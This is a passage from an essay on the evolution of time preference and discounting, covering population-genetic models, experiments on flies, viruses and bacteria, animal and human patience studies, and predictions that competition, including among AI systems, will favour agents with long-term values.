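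Sexual reproduction doesn't necessarily make the decay faster, because a parent's descendants double in number as their relatedness halves. Lehmann finds that if both sexes disperse at the same rate, relatedness to the group still falls by that rate each generation. If the rates differ, it eventually falls by their average. In a village where every daughter marries out and every son stays, relatedness would halve each generation, leaving about a millionth of it after 20 generations.

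### One discount rate for oneself and another for the group

Sozou (2009), in *Individual and social discounting in a viscous population*, extended this approach to individuals who can live and breed for many years. Individuals die at rate k, and each newborn moves to another group with probability m. Whole groups disappear at rate g, and copies of other groups replace them. The total population stays constant.

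Selection then favors an individual that discounts benefits to itself at g + k, because it collects them only if both it and its group survive. It should discount benefits to its group at g + km, because a death in the group reduces its relatedness to later members only if a newcomer takes the empty place, which happens with probability m.

With mortality of 3% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk that the group disappears, the rates are:

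| Who receives the benefit | Discount rate per year | Weight after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | 3.1% | 0.0000002 |
| The group, if 10% of newborns disperse | 0.4% | 0.14 |
| The group, if 1% disperse | 0.13% | 0.52 |
| The group, if none disperse | 0.1% | 0.61 |

The weight in the last row is the one a non-discounting agent would use, since it allows only for the risk that the group will no longer exist. This is the closest any of these models comes to favoring a discount rate of zero. But without dispersal, everyone in a group is a copy of the same ancestor, so an extra birth replaces one copy with another. Selection therefore acts only on benefits that help the group replace other groups.

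A low discount rate for the group doesn't make individuals generous. In a group of ten, an extra birth to a random member today is worth only a tenth as much to an individual as an extra birth of its own. With 10% dispersal, the two become equally valuable at a delay of about 85 years, when the individual will probably be dead. Group size doesn't affect the discount rate in Sozou's model, but in a group of 1,000 an extra birth to a random member today would be worth only a thousandth as much to the individual as one of its own.

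Selection favors investing in the group much more strongly when contributions are compulsory. If all ten members must contribute, each needs to provide the group with only slightly more than it could have kept for itself, rather than ten times as much. Compulsion does not change the discount rate, because it raises the value of immediate and delayed benefits to the group by the same proportion.

Robson and Szentes found a gap between returns on private and public capital, which also implies that people are more patient in collective choices than in private ones. The gap doesn't show whether people have any pure time preference, because returns also depend on growth and risk.

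### When descendants stay nearby

In the models so far, a migrant is equally likely to join any other group, but most animals settle closer to home. Lehmann's *The adaptive dynamics of niche constructing traits in spatially subdivided populations* places the groups along a line or on a grid and allows an individual's actions to affect any group at any later time. The model weights each effect by the chance that its recipient descends from the individual.

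On a very long line, descendants spread out slowly and some wander back. After t generations, the chance that somebody at an ancestor's old home descends from that ancestor is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so it halves between generations 25 and 100. If it fell by a constant 10% a generation, it would shrink to about 1/2,700 of its starting value over the same period. The discount rate for a benefit at the old home is about 2% a generation after 25 generations and 0.5% after 100. Both the rate and the total weight on the benefit keep falling toward zero.

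In *The evolution of social discounting in hierarchically clustered populations*, Lehmann and Rousset (2011) find a similar pattern when families belong to villages, villages to clans and clans to tribes. If dispersal is mostly local, the favored discount rate generally falls with delay. They note that individuals with such preferences may reverse their plans. While an individual is alive and at home, its relatedness to the group starts again from its present value, so its weights restart each year. In the earlier models of reproduction, falling discount rates didn't cause reversals because the weights depended on age.

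They also find that a benefit to any group loses all its value to selection in the very long run, as long as individuals can die. The discount rate is zero in one limiting case, where survival from one period to the next is almost certain. In that case, hardly anyone dies or is born over any fixed number of periods, so relatedness has no time to change. This case therefore doesn't show that selection can favor equal weights across generations.

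### Benefits that reach everyone

When the number of groups is limited, having descendants among the recipients is no longer enough. Lehmann shows that descendants must be more common among the recipients than in the population as a whole. Suppose there are 100 valleys, and 10% of each generation moves to another valley at random. After 20 generations, the chance that a person's line goes back to one particular valley is about 12.8% for people living in that valley and 0.88% for people in any other, compared with an average of 1% across all valleys.

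Selection weighs a benefit to each valley by the difference from this average. The home valley's weight is +11.8 percentage points, and the other 99 valleys each have a weight of about −0.12, for a total of −11.8. A benefit that goes equally to people in all 100 valleys therefore has a total weight of exactly zero, however large it is, since it gives everyone more descendants without changing anyone's share.

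The negative weights mean that selection can favor harming individuals not yet born, even when doing so lowers the actor's own fitness. Lehmann suggests that bacteria may do this by releasing toxins that outlast them and suppress competing strains. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, study a trait that creates either a lasting resource or a lasting poison, both of which can spread from place to place. Producing either one lowers an individual's own fitness. Selection favors the resource if it tends to end up where the producer's descendants live, and the poison if it tends to end up elsewhere.

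A family whose descendants stay in its valley gains from enriching the soil there. But if the family's effects on a river are all felt in the next valley, where few of its descendants live, it gains nothing from keeping the water clean and may gain from fouling it. Mullon and colleagues find that such "posthumous spite" evolves readily in their model. An agent that did not discount the future but cared only about its descendants' share of the distant population would also foul the river if doing so took little enough effort.

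### Leaving something uneaten

Restraint is another way to provide for later generations. In the group of ten with 10% dispersal, a forager that leaves one tuber in the ground gains only if that tuber yields more than 11 for the next generation, because nine tenths of the group will then have local ancestry and only a tenth of that ancestry will be the forager's.

Lehmann models restraint in consuming a resource that renews itself but gradually disappears on its own. Restraint can evolve only if consumption slows the renewal, so that eating less creates a surplus. Otherwise selection drives the resource to extinction. Restraint also evolves more easily when individuals forage over a small area, their young settle nearby and little of the resource is lost naturally. Lehmann therefore thinks herders who live in small, mobile groups are unlikely to have evolved much restraint.

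In a fully mixed population, future effects have no influence on selection. A gene that gives its carriers more offspring than their rivals will spread even if it eventually causes the whole population to die out. Parasites face a similar problem with the hosts they share, and biologists have tested this in experiments with viruses.

### Keeping the benefit and the preference

A family can keep a benefit to itself if it can exclude other people. If the patient family's descendants own the forest and can enforce their claim, everyone who collects timber is a descendant, even if some have moved away, so dispersal no longer reduces the weight on the benefit. Many animals inherit what earlier generations built. Lehmann mentions beaver dams that pass between generations for up to hundreds of years, and nests in which one ant queen succeeds another. Whether such inheritance is exclusive depends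 on how often outsiders take over.

The heirs must also inherit the preference for planting. If 5% of them lose it in each generation, only 36% still have it after 20 generations, and timber that goes to the rest doesn't help spread the preference. If the valley is also open to newcomers and relatedness falls by 10% a generation, the two losses together reduce the weight to about 4% after 20 generations.

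Teaching could reduce this loss. If half of all newcomers adopted the valley's preference, a 10% loss per generation would become a 5% loss. Those newcomers would carry on the preference without being descended from anyone in the valley, so a benefit to them could help it spread. Teaching would have to stay reliable over many generations, including those that see no return from the trees.

### A disaster that would hit everyone

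The benefits of preventing a disaster are especially hard to keep for oneself. Suppose 1,000 people live in a valley, 100 of them in patient families, and a flood in 20 generations will kill half of those without protection. The patient families can build a wall that protects the whole valley or a shelter that holds only their own descendants. Either project lowers their growth by 1% a generation relative to their neighbors, while crowding keeps the total population at 1,000 until the flood.

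| After the flood | Patient people | Others | Patient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prepared | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| A wall protected everyone | 83 | 917 | 8% |
| A shelter protected only patient families | 83 | 458 | 15% |

The wall saves 500 lives, and the patient families have more survivors than they would without it. Their share of the population still falls, because their neighbors get the same protection without giving up any growth. A wall that reduced the families' growth less would only slow this decline. The shelter raises their share as long as it reduces their growth per generation by less than about 3.4%.

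If the patient families could make everyone pay equally for the wall, their share of the population would stay at 10%. Non-discounting preferences could persist but wouldn't spread, because selection would favor neither the people who wanted the wall nor those who paid for it unwillingly.

Competition with other valleys can make the wall worthwhile. Suppose the flood threatens two valleys of 1,000 people each, and 40% of the people are patient. If the patient people are spread evenly, they build a wall in each valley and their share falls to 35%. If all 800 patient people live in one valley, only that valley has a wall. Their share there falls from 80% to 77%, but half the people in the other valley die, so patient people make up 51% of all survivors.

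This gain lasts only if people from the protected valley can settle the empty land. If the other valley refills from its own survivors, the patient type's share across both valleys drops to 38%, lower than before. Steady movement between the valleys would also erode the advantage, as in the brush fire example. The patient type therefore does best if its members settle new land as a group, as the groups in Sozou's model do.

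Groups may also spread by finding places nobody has used. *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche* (Wilder and Stanley, 2015) finds that altruism can become widespread if altruistic groups open up new niches more often than other groups do, even though selection opposes altruism within every niche. By the same reasoning, patient groups could spread if their foresight let them settle dry land that impatient groups couldn't live on. Within each settlement, people who used the reservoirs without maintaining them would still have an advantage over those who maintained them.

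The low dispersal that patience depends on may not last. In a model in *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024), lower similarity among the members of a patch favors more dispersal, which reduces survival there and lowers the patch's long-term quality. More dispersal also makes neighbors less similar, so a population that begins to mix could move steadily away from the conditions that favor caring about a place's future.

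A disaster that destroyed the whole world, as igniting the atmosphere would have done, would leave no rival groups. Sozou points out that without "competition between planets," selection has no direct way to favor behavior that benefits a whole planet. People may still care about the planet's distant future because their ancestors' concern for future generations mostly affected their own communities, where many of the beneficiaries were kin. Selection could have produced that concern without favoring its use on a global scale.

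## Experiments and measurements on microbes, animals and people

A fruit fly can hatch, grow up and breed within two weeks, so biologists can watch selection act over many generations, which would take centuries in people. In experiments on flies, they have changed how much late offspring count toward the next generation. They have also used viruses and bacteria to find out when restraint spreads. Other researchers have measured how long animals and people will wait for a reward.

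### Flies bred from old parents

In 1980, the biologist Michael Rose divided a laboratory population of fruit flies into ten lines. He bred each generation of the five control lines from the eggs of two-week-old flies. In the other five, he gradually raised the age of the mothers to ten weeks, so only flies that were still alive and fertile at that age had descendants (Hutchinson 1990, *Quantitative Genetics of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila melanogaster*).

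Rose (1984) reported in *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster* that ageing came consistently later in the late-bred lines. Parker, Kohn and colleagues (2020) studied the same lines decades later and reported in *Genetic Basis of Increased Lifespan and Postponed Senescence in Drosophila melanogaster* that the late-bred flies lived twice as long as the controls. Leo Luckinbill and colleagues also published a similar experiment in 1984, with controls that bred at random ages. After at least 144 generations, their selected flies lived about 40–50% longer than the controls, according to *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila* by Fabian, Garschall and colleagues (2018).

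In both experiments, the long-lived flies laid fewer eggs when young. Hutchinson reports that Rose's late-bred flies also had smaller ovaries early in life and survived starvation and drought better. To find genes behind this trade-off, Parker and colleagues reduced the activity of 57 candidate genes, one at a time. For 23 of them, this had opposite effects on lifespan and number of offspring. But when they counted offspring in the fly lines themselves, young flies from the long-lived lines had about as many as young flies from the other lines, so long-lived flies may give up less early reproduction than the egg counts suggested.

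Rose's experiment shows that selection can favor later reproduction, but early and late eggs didn't count equally in it. Eggs laid in week two contributed nothing to the next generation in the late-bred lines, and neither did eggs laid in week ten in the control lines. A fly that put equal effort into every egg would have wasted some of that effort in either set of lines.

The late-bred lines also lasted only because Rose kept them apart from the controls. Suppose both types had shared a cage with plenty of food and doubled their numbers every generation. In ten weeks the late breeders would have doubled once, while the early breeders would have doubled five times, multiplying by 32.

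Some of the added lifespan may be a recovery rather than a gain. Before Rose divided it, the population had bred at two weeks of age for more than 130 generations, so selection did little to remove mutations that do harm later in life. Linnen, Tatar and Promislow (2001), in *Cultural artifacts*, suggest that selecting such flies for long life may only restore vigor that they lost in the laboratory. That would change the explanation of the longer lives, but the lost vigor would itself be an effect of giving late births no weight. Mueller (1987), in *Evolution of accelerated senescence in laboratory populations of Drosophila*, kept six populations in two different environments for more than 120 generations. Hutchinson reports that late egg-laying fell where selection on it was relaxed, while early egg-laying did not change.

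Not every experiment of this kind has worked. In *Parental age effect on the longevity and healthspan*, fly lines bred from parents 20 or 40 days old had lifespans 10–30% shorter than lines bred from parents about four days old. Old parents may harm their offspring directly, and if a line has little genetic variation, selection can't make up for this. Hutchinson describes work by Luckinbill and Clare showing that flies raised in uncrowded conditions respond much less to selection for late breeding, which may explain some earlier failures.

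### Restrained and greedy microbes

Flies that laid eggs late were producing their own offspring, whereas a virus that infects bacteria slowly leaves hosts alive that other viruses can also use. Those bacteria could support the slow virus's later generations, but a faster virus in the same place can infect them first.

Suppose a restrained virus produces 100 offspring in a well of bacteria that it has to itself, while a greedy one produces 40 because it destroys the bacteria too quickly. If they share a well, the greedy virus still produces 40 and the restrained one produces none. The restrained virus therefore produces more offspring on average as long as fewer than 60% of its wells also contain the greedy one.

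In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this idea with T4, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A robot moved small samples among the wells of laboratory plates, either only between neighboring wells or between any wells. Local migration favored restrained viruses, while wide migration favored greedy ones, which were better competitors but less productive.

A follow-up experiment, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, found part of the genetic cause. Mutations in a single gene region were enough to make the virus greedy, and they could explain why more competitive viruses tended to be less productive. The greedy type can therefore arise easily in a population of restrained viruses. *Social Bacteriophages* explains that restraint can survive because groups containing greedy viruses grow fast at first, but groups of restrained viruses eventually outcompete them.

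Local migration doesn't always favor gentler parasites. In Kerr's experiment, the restrained viruses preserved the bacterial population by infecting fewer bacteria, not by exploiting each one less. Leggett, Wild and colleagues point out in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that a parasite can also have low transmission because it exploits its host quickly. Selection for low transmission may therefore produce a parasite that kills faster.

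Limited migration may not be enough by itself, either. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr worked with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a poison that kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the poisoner.

If the resistant strain grows faster, it displaces more poisoners. With fewer poisoners around, the sensitive strain spreads and displaces the resistant strain. Fast growth therefore brings a delayed penalty, which falls mainly on the fast growers if bacteria move only between neighboring wells.

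Nahum and colleagues compared three treatments and then tested how well the evolved resistant bacteria competed with their ancestor:

| Migration | Other two strains | Competitive ability that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighboring wells | Present | Lowest |
| Between any wells | Present | Higher |
| Between neighboring wells | Absent | Higher |

Restraint evolved only when fast growth brought a delayed penalty on the fast growers' own neighborhood. This agrees with the models of shared benefits, in which selection favors a contribution to the future only if enough of the return reaches the contributor's relatives. But the delays in these experiments were hours or days, and when some groups failed, others were still there to replace them. No fly or virus had to value the future, because the experimenters or the surroundings determined which types left descendants.

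### How long animals wait

Animals with brains can choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. In 2005, Jeffrey Stevens, Elizabeth Hallinan and Marc Hauser offered two small monkey species a choice between two food pellets immediately and six after a delay. They lengthened the delay until the monkeys chose each option equally often. Cotton-top tamarins reached this point at about 8 seconds and common marmosets at about 14.

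Marmosets and tamarins may differ in patience because they feed differently. Marmosets gnaw holes in trees and wait for gum to flow, while tamarins eat more insects, which they must catch at once. If this explanation is right, selection can adjust patience to a species' way of life, but only over delays of seconds.

Apes waited longer when Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered them the same two amounts in 2007. Bonobos waited about 74 seconds and chimpanzees about 123. In a later experiment, reported in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees chose the larger reward on 64% of trials when it took one minute to arrive and 55% when it took two. Bonobos chose it on 55% and 47% of trials.

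People aren't always more patient than other animals. Rosati and colleagues found that chimpanzees waited two minutes for a food reward on 72% of trials, and people on only 19%. The same people were much more willing to wait for money, a difference that a single discount rate for each species would not capture.

Taken literally, the animal results imply extreme impatience. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) note that animals in standard tests often treat a reward as worth half as much after a delay of a few seconds. If its value halved every five seconds, a reward a minute away would be worth 1/4,096 of the same reward now. No plausible death rate could produce such a preference, and an animal that followed it consistently would have little reason to look for food.

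A short-sighted rule may nevertheless work well in the wild, even if it yields less food in some choices. Suppose a bird can have two pieces of food after 5 seconds or four after 35, and that a one-minute pause follows either choice. If the bird compares food per second of delay and ignores the pause, it chooses the small reward, because 2/5 is more than 4/35. It then gets about 111 pieces an hour, but would get 152 if it always chose the large reward.

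Wild birds more often have to choose between staying where they are feeding and leaving. A bird that has just found two pieces in a bush can stay 30 seconds for two more, or spend a minute flying to another bush and 5 seconds finding two pieces there. Using the same short-sighted rule, the bird compares 2/30 with 2/65, so it stays and gets 152 pieces an hour. In choices like this one, the rule always leads to the option with the higher long-run intake, because the bird counts the travel time as part of the delay.

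In 2001, David Stephens and Dack Anderson gave captive blue jays the standard test, a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and a task in which they decided whether to leave a patch of food. The amounts and times matched, but the jays came closer to the highest long-run intake in the patch task. Blanchard and Hayden similarly found that four rhesus monkeys were more patient in a computerized foraging task than in the standard test. An equation for the best time to leave a patch predicted the monkeys' foraging well, while a discount rate estimated from the standard test predicted it poorly. A monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day was not especially patient in the other.

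These results weaken the argument that selection must have made animals value the future very little. A jay may have inherited a rule for choosing based only on the next meal because that rule produced more food over a whole season. The tests also don't show whether any animal gives weight to outcomes it will never experience. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) lists finding the best measures of delayed gratification among the problems that still need work.

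### Measured rates in people

Human discount rates are much lower than those of animals in such tests, but higher than would be expected from mortality. Growiec and Prettner report that a 2022 meta-analysis by Jindřich Matoušek and colleagues put the average at about 33% a year, with very wide uncertainty. At that rate, someone would want $133 next year in place of $100 now. Robson and Samuelson cite lower estimates, of up to 12–20%.

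If death rates of 1–4% a year were the only reason to discount and the population were not growing, the same person would accept between $101 and about $104 in a year instead of $100 now. Even the repeated population collapses that Robson and Robalino considered would raise the discount rate favored by evolution only to about 5.5%. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, the rates predicted from mortality are 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in people and animals.

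A discount rate of 33% a year can't describe all of a person's choices. It would make a year of retirement 30 years away worth about 1/5,200 of a year today, so nearly everyone would reach old age with no savings. Growiec and Prettner note that macroeconomic models, which have to fit saving and interest rates across whole economies, typically use about 5% a year.

The discount rates measured in experiments also change with the circumstances. People discount more when their health is at stake than when money is, and they seem to be more patient in natural landscapes than in urban ones. Surroundings shouldn't affect pure time preference if evolution had fixed it at 33%.

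Doubt about payment could account for much of the gap. Suppose a woman has no pure time preference but believes that any delayed payment has a 5% chance of never arriving, however long the delay. She will want about $105 later to give up $100 now. If the delay is a month, an experimenter will calculate her annual discount rate as about 85%. If it is a year, the rate will be 5.3%, and if it is ten years, about 0.5%.

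*Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* mentions evidence that people in foraging and gardening societies discount future rewards more steeply, but cautions that they may simply be less sure of receiving them.

Poverty can raise measured rates in several ways. The waiting costs described earlier are one. Tannira and Bettencourt add another, which depends on how close a person is to the minimum needed to survive. They show that if a reward grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, a person whose aversion to risk is η should treat it as if it grew at only

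g − ησ²/2.

If η is 2 for a rich person and the value of savings fluctuates by 10% a year, the risk has the same effect as lowering growth by 1 percentage point. If a poor person with the same basic attitude to risk has 100 units of resources and needs 90 to survive, their effective η is 2 × 100/(100 − 90), or 20. For them, the same fluctuations have the same effect as lowering growth by 10 points. Together with a death rate of 3%, this could make someone with no pure time preference look as if they discounted at 13% a year.

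Tannira and Bettencourt point out that food spoils while money can earn interest, so people should appear to discount food faster than money even if they care equally about the future in both cases.

Dread can have the opposite effect when the outcome is a loss. If a man discounts at 5% a year but worrying about a $100 bill is as bad as losing $2.50 a year, he will seem to discount the bill at only 2.5% over short delays. If worrying is as bad as losing $7.50 a year, he will pay immediately rather than wait. An experimenter who looked only at the bill might conclude that the man cared more about the future than the present.

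People may still have some pure time preference, but the gap between 4% and 33% doesn't measure it. To measure it, an experimenter would have to know what each person expected to happen to the reward, to their own needs and to their other opportunities while they waited.

### Falling rates and changes of mind

People's discount rates usually fall as the delay gets longer. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a hyperbola, which gives a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.33, a reward one year away has a weight of 0.75, the same as at a constant rate of 33%. A reward 30 years away has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.0002 at the constant rate, and by then the weight is falling by only about 3% a year.

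In 1998, Sozou showed that uncertainty about risk could produce exactly this curve. Suppose a constant risk h might destroy a reward, so its chance of lasting t years is e^(−ht), but nobody knows how large h is. If every h above zero is possible and larger values are less likely according to an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + kt).

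The average falls ever more slowly because rewards that face high risks tend to be lost early, so those that last for decades are mostly the ones that faced low risks. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general formula in which the curve approaches exponential discounting as people become more certain about the risk.

An agent without pure time preference would therefore discount hyperbolically if it faced this kind of uncertainty, but it wouldn't change its mind as the reward got closer. In the earlier example, a person with weights of 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is in days, preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but took the $100 when day 30 arrived. If uncertainty about a daily risk had produced those weights, 30 days without a loss would be evidence that the risk was low. The person's average estimate of the risk would have dropped from 20% to about 3% a day. The $110 due a day later would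 then be worth about $107, so the person would still wait.

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proposed in 2005 that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive could explain such reversals. Suppose a bird can eat five berries from one bush on day 10, or seven from another bush, whose berries have a 30% chance of ripening on day 5 and a 70% chance of ripening on day 20. The bird can visit only one bush, and each day there is a 5% chance that something will prevent it from eating at all.

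On day 0, the five berries are worth 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 3.0. The seven are worth 7 × (0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.95²⁰), or about 3.4, so the bird plans to wait for those. If they still aren't ripe on day 10, they are worth only 7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 4.2, so the bird does better to eat the five that are ready. It changes its plan because of what it learned, while valuing the future as much as before.

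If selection gave animals a general tendency to grow impatient when food is close, they might show it even in a laboratory where rewards never come early. The argument explains how such a tendency could be useful, but it doesn't show that people's preference reversals have this origin.

### Inherited patience and numbers of children

Selection can change patience only if children inherit it to some degree. Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in patience is due to genes by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If patience scores have a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, the usual estimate is twice the difference, or 50%.

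Andrey Anokhin and colleagues offered adolescent twins a choice between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. They reported in 2011 that genes accounted for 30% of the variation in the twins' choices at age 12 and 51% at age 14. In 2018, Sandra Sanchez-Roige and colleagues found that common genetic variants accounted for about 12% of the variation in discounting among about 23,000 adults. Their method misses rare variants, so it usually gives a lower figure than twin studies.

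These percentages describe differences between people in one setting. They don't show how much of an average rate of 33% is genetic, or whether the genes affect pure time preference rather than something else, such as trust or skill with numbers. *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions* describes people whose discounting falls as their way of life changes. Changed circumstances seem a more likely cause than genetic change, which usually takes many generations.

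In 2016, the economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak argued that where crops gave a high return on planting and waiting, patient people had more food and more surviving children, and others learned to value patience. They found that people from regions with higher potential crop yields before 1500 are more oriented toward the long term today. The same was true of the children of immigrants from those regions, even though they grew up elsewhere, which suggests that families pass the trait on.

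Galor and Özak also used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which raised potential yields in some places much more than in others. Larger increases were associated with more long-term orientation, which makes it less likely that the link exists simply because patient people moved to good farmland. But parents can pass on patience by teaching as well as through genes, and the study doesn't separate the two. The delay studied is also only the time between planting and harvest, usually less than a year.

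Stefanski and Trew found little data on whether patient people now have more children. A simple calculation shows what such data could establish. Suppose that genes account for 40% of the variation in patience, and that parents, counted once for each child, are on average a tenth of a standard deviation more patient than the population.

If patience itself causes people to have the extra children, average patience should rise by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04 standard deviations, per generation. At that rate, it would take 25 generations, or more than 600 years, to rise by one standard deviation. Patience would fall at the same rate if patient people had fewer children by the same margin. An effect this small would be hard to detect in one generation, especially because education and income affect both patience and family size.

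### Delays longer than a lifetime

Almost all of this evidence concerns rewards that the chooser could live to receive. The monkeys waited seconds and the twins a week. A person may care a great deal about the year 2500 or not at all, whether they are perfectly patient about retirement or unable to resist food on the table.

Extending the curves doesn't show how people would weigh a benefit to their descendants, because the people who supplied the data were choosing for themselves. If the hyperbola with k = 0.33 held for 500 years, it would give a benefit at that date a weight of 1/166, close to the 1/145 that the impatient families in the valley give it by discounting at a constant 1%. A person with either preference might plant the same number of trees, although the hyperbola's discount rate is 33 times as high at first.

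A few surveys have asked about longer delays. In the early 1990s, Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked Americans to choose between programs that would save lives now and programs that would save more lives later. The typical respondent valued one life saved today as much as about 44 lives saved 100 years from now, which implies a discount rate of 3.8% a year. For a five-year delay, the rate was about 17%.

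Even these answers may not reveal a pure time preference. Someone may choose to save lives now because they expect future people to find their own solutions, or because they doubt that a century-long program will be carried out. Shane Frederick found in 2003 that the results depended heavily on how he worded the question, and some wordings produced little or no discounting of future lives. The respondents also gave up nothing by answering, whereas a family that plants a forest for its descendants gives up the crops it could have grown there.

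## Predictions that selection will come to favour long-term values

Competition among people's descendants could produce concern for the distant future even if evolution gave people little of it. Several writers have predicted that it will, mostly because they expect future agents, including machines, to plan further ahead than people do and to copy their own values more accurately.

### Patient, asexual descendants

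In his 1997 message recommending Hansson and Stuart's paper, Hanson also predicted that people would get better at exchanging information by means other than sex, after which the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should prevail. Our descendants would then be very patient, risk-averse and asexual, and would update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

Hanson credited Hansson and Stuart with finding that sexual reproduction favors discounting by a factor of two per generation, and that young men discount much more heavily than children or men over 35. These findings match Rogers's 1994 paper instead. Rogers notes that Hansson and Stuart's model leaves out both sexual reproduction and time preference within a generation. Hansson and Stuart found that selection favors weighing generations equally.

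The mix-up barely weakens the prediction, because their model describes the kind of asexual family Hanson had in mind. But the factor of two applies only when a benefit goes to one heir or must be divided among several. Switching to asexual reproduction would therefore change what parents leave to their children more than how they save for themselves.

Hanson's other source was Blume and Easley's 1992 paper on investors, which he summarized fairly. In *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), they explain that the winning rule in that paper is the one an investor with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and a high enough discount factor would follow. But in their later models with complete markets and bounded income, attitudes to risk don't affect which investor survives, so selection would favor patience and accurate beliefs but not risk aversion.

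Later that day, in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997), he added that these descendants would grow as fast as possible, like self-replicating machines. "Patient" is then a misleading word for their behavior. If a population doubles every year, a type that gives up one copy this year must gain at least two next year to keep its share, so its members might refuse almost every offer to wait even if they care only about the distant future.

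### The same strategy for different goals

A broader prediction, published online in 2013, was that competition won't necessarily favor the selfish, though people often assume it does. Anyone who wants to shape the distant future, selfish or not, must first survive, gather resources and hold off rivals. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spends everything on happiness today, the second will take the rest of the universe. If the first is a capable planner, it will therefore expand first and make people happy later.

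According to this argument, selection among capable planners would be neutral between their values, except that it would favor patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and some people will use their political power to shape the next century's government instead of winning today's disputes. In a thousand years, the most influential agents would be those whose predecessors cared about that time, and desires about one's own near future would have died out.

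The two claims are compatible if selection favours agents who want things in the distant future, whatever those things are. If one family wants a cathedral in the year 3000 and another wants a vast orchard then, both will save until they can build or plant. A third family that wants a cathedral now will spend its money and soon have less than either.

In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), Hanson predicted that competition would keep selecting for nations, firms, families and other groups that can plan further ahead, until groups with a long view dominate. He thought the day this happens might be among the most important in the future, because the dominant groups would no longer neglect risks to humanity's survival. He also thought it would require little coordination, since each group would gain from taking a longer view whether or not the others did.

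These predictions depend on four conditions. Agents must be able to act effectively over long periods, their values must pass intact to their successors, their property and influence must last, and competition must continue long enough for patient agents to win.

### Acting over long spans

So far, few agents have met the first condition. According to the 2013 argument, this is one reason selection hasn't favoured agents who care about the distant future. Animals multiply by following drives such as hunger and lust, with little regard for distant consequences, rather than by working backward from a distant goal. Similarly, an organization that values growth for its own sake can expand aggressively, while one that needs growth only as a means often struggles to expand without compromising its aims.

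Hanson observes that predators plan for part of a chase, that farmers had to learn to save grain for a year, and that modern organizations can reliably manage modest plans for a few years. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he says that 8% of world production goes to projects costing over a billion dollars each, which usually run late, cost too much and lose money overall. He considers three explanations for the neglect of the long run: genes still control culture, people reason badly about distant plans, or cultures haven't yet learned whom to trust with such plans. He favors the third.

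Bad incentives make the problem worse. Hanson points out that someone whose five-year plan fails may lose their career, while someone who makes a bad fifty-year plan can retire before anyone finds out. He suggests creating betting markets on long-term outcomes, and freeing some organizations from close control while selecting them for their ability to grow their assets. He admits that he is uneasy about powerful organizations with preferences unlike those of living people.

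Valuing the distant future doesn't always require a detailed long-term plan. If such a plan has a 2% chance of becoming useless each year, it has about one chance in 24,000 of lasting 500 years. An owner that aims to keep its assets growing can instead decide each year how to do so. Hanson made a similar point in 1997 about children, who spend much of their time learning skills that will be useful later. They don't need to foresee the benefits, as long as they make choices that lead to them.

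Machines may eventually plan better than people. In 2018, Hanson wrote that machine learning systems mostly reacted to current conditions, even when their designers selected them for results at the end of a game. Since then, AI systems have rapidly become able to complete longer tasks, especially in software.

Only an agent that both values the distant future and can plan for it fits the prediction. The length of a task doesn't show how much a system values the future, since a system could spend a month designing a bridge and give no weight to whether it stands in 100 years. A system could also care about the year 3000 but be unable to plan beyond tomorrow.

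### Copying values

According to the 2013 argument, poor copying of values is also to blame. Parents can't choose their children's values, so each generation starts with a fresh set. A foundation can act only through its staff, so its values gradually drift back toward those of the population it hires from. If each generation of staff preserved 90% of the founder's aims, only about 7% would remain after 25 generations.

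Hanson's second message of 1997 applies the same reasoning to ideas. Suppose an idea leads its holder to consume less so that a later person can have more, but the later person has only a 10% chance of holding the same idea. The sacrifice helps the idea spread only if the later person gains more than ten times what the holder gives up. For a gene that leads a parent to sacrifice for one child, the threshold is only two times, because the child has an even chance of carrying the gene. Badly copied ideas should therefore encourage more impatience than genes do.

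Machines could copy values much more accurately. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government might use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to preserve a constitution. The government would give an AI system the goal of enforcing the constitution and the power to do so, then store copies of the system in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could load the original to check whether they still had the same goal.

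The essay describes other ways to preserve values. People might live indefinitely, design their successors' preferences or alter their own minds so that certain beliefs could never change. If a machine built a new successor every year and each successor kept 99.98% of its predecessor's values, about 90% would remain after 500 years.

Accurate copying preserves only the values that the first system has, and developers can't yet reliably give AI systems the values they intend. It preserves impatience as accurately as patience. But because it makes inheritance reliable, small differences in growth between patient and impatient agents can add up over many generations.

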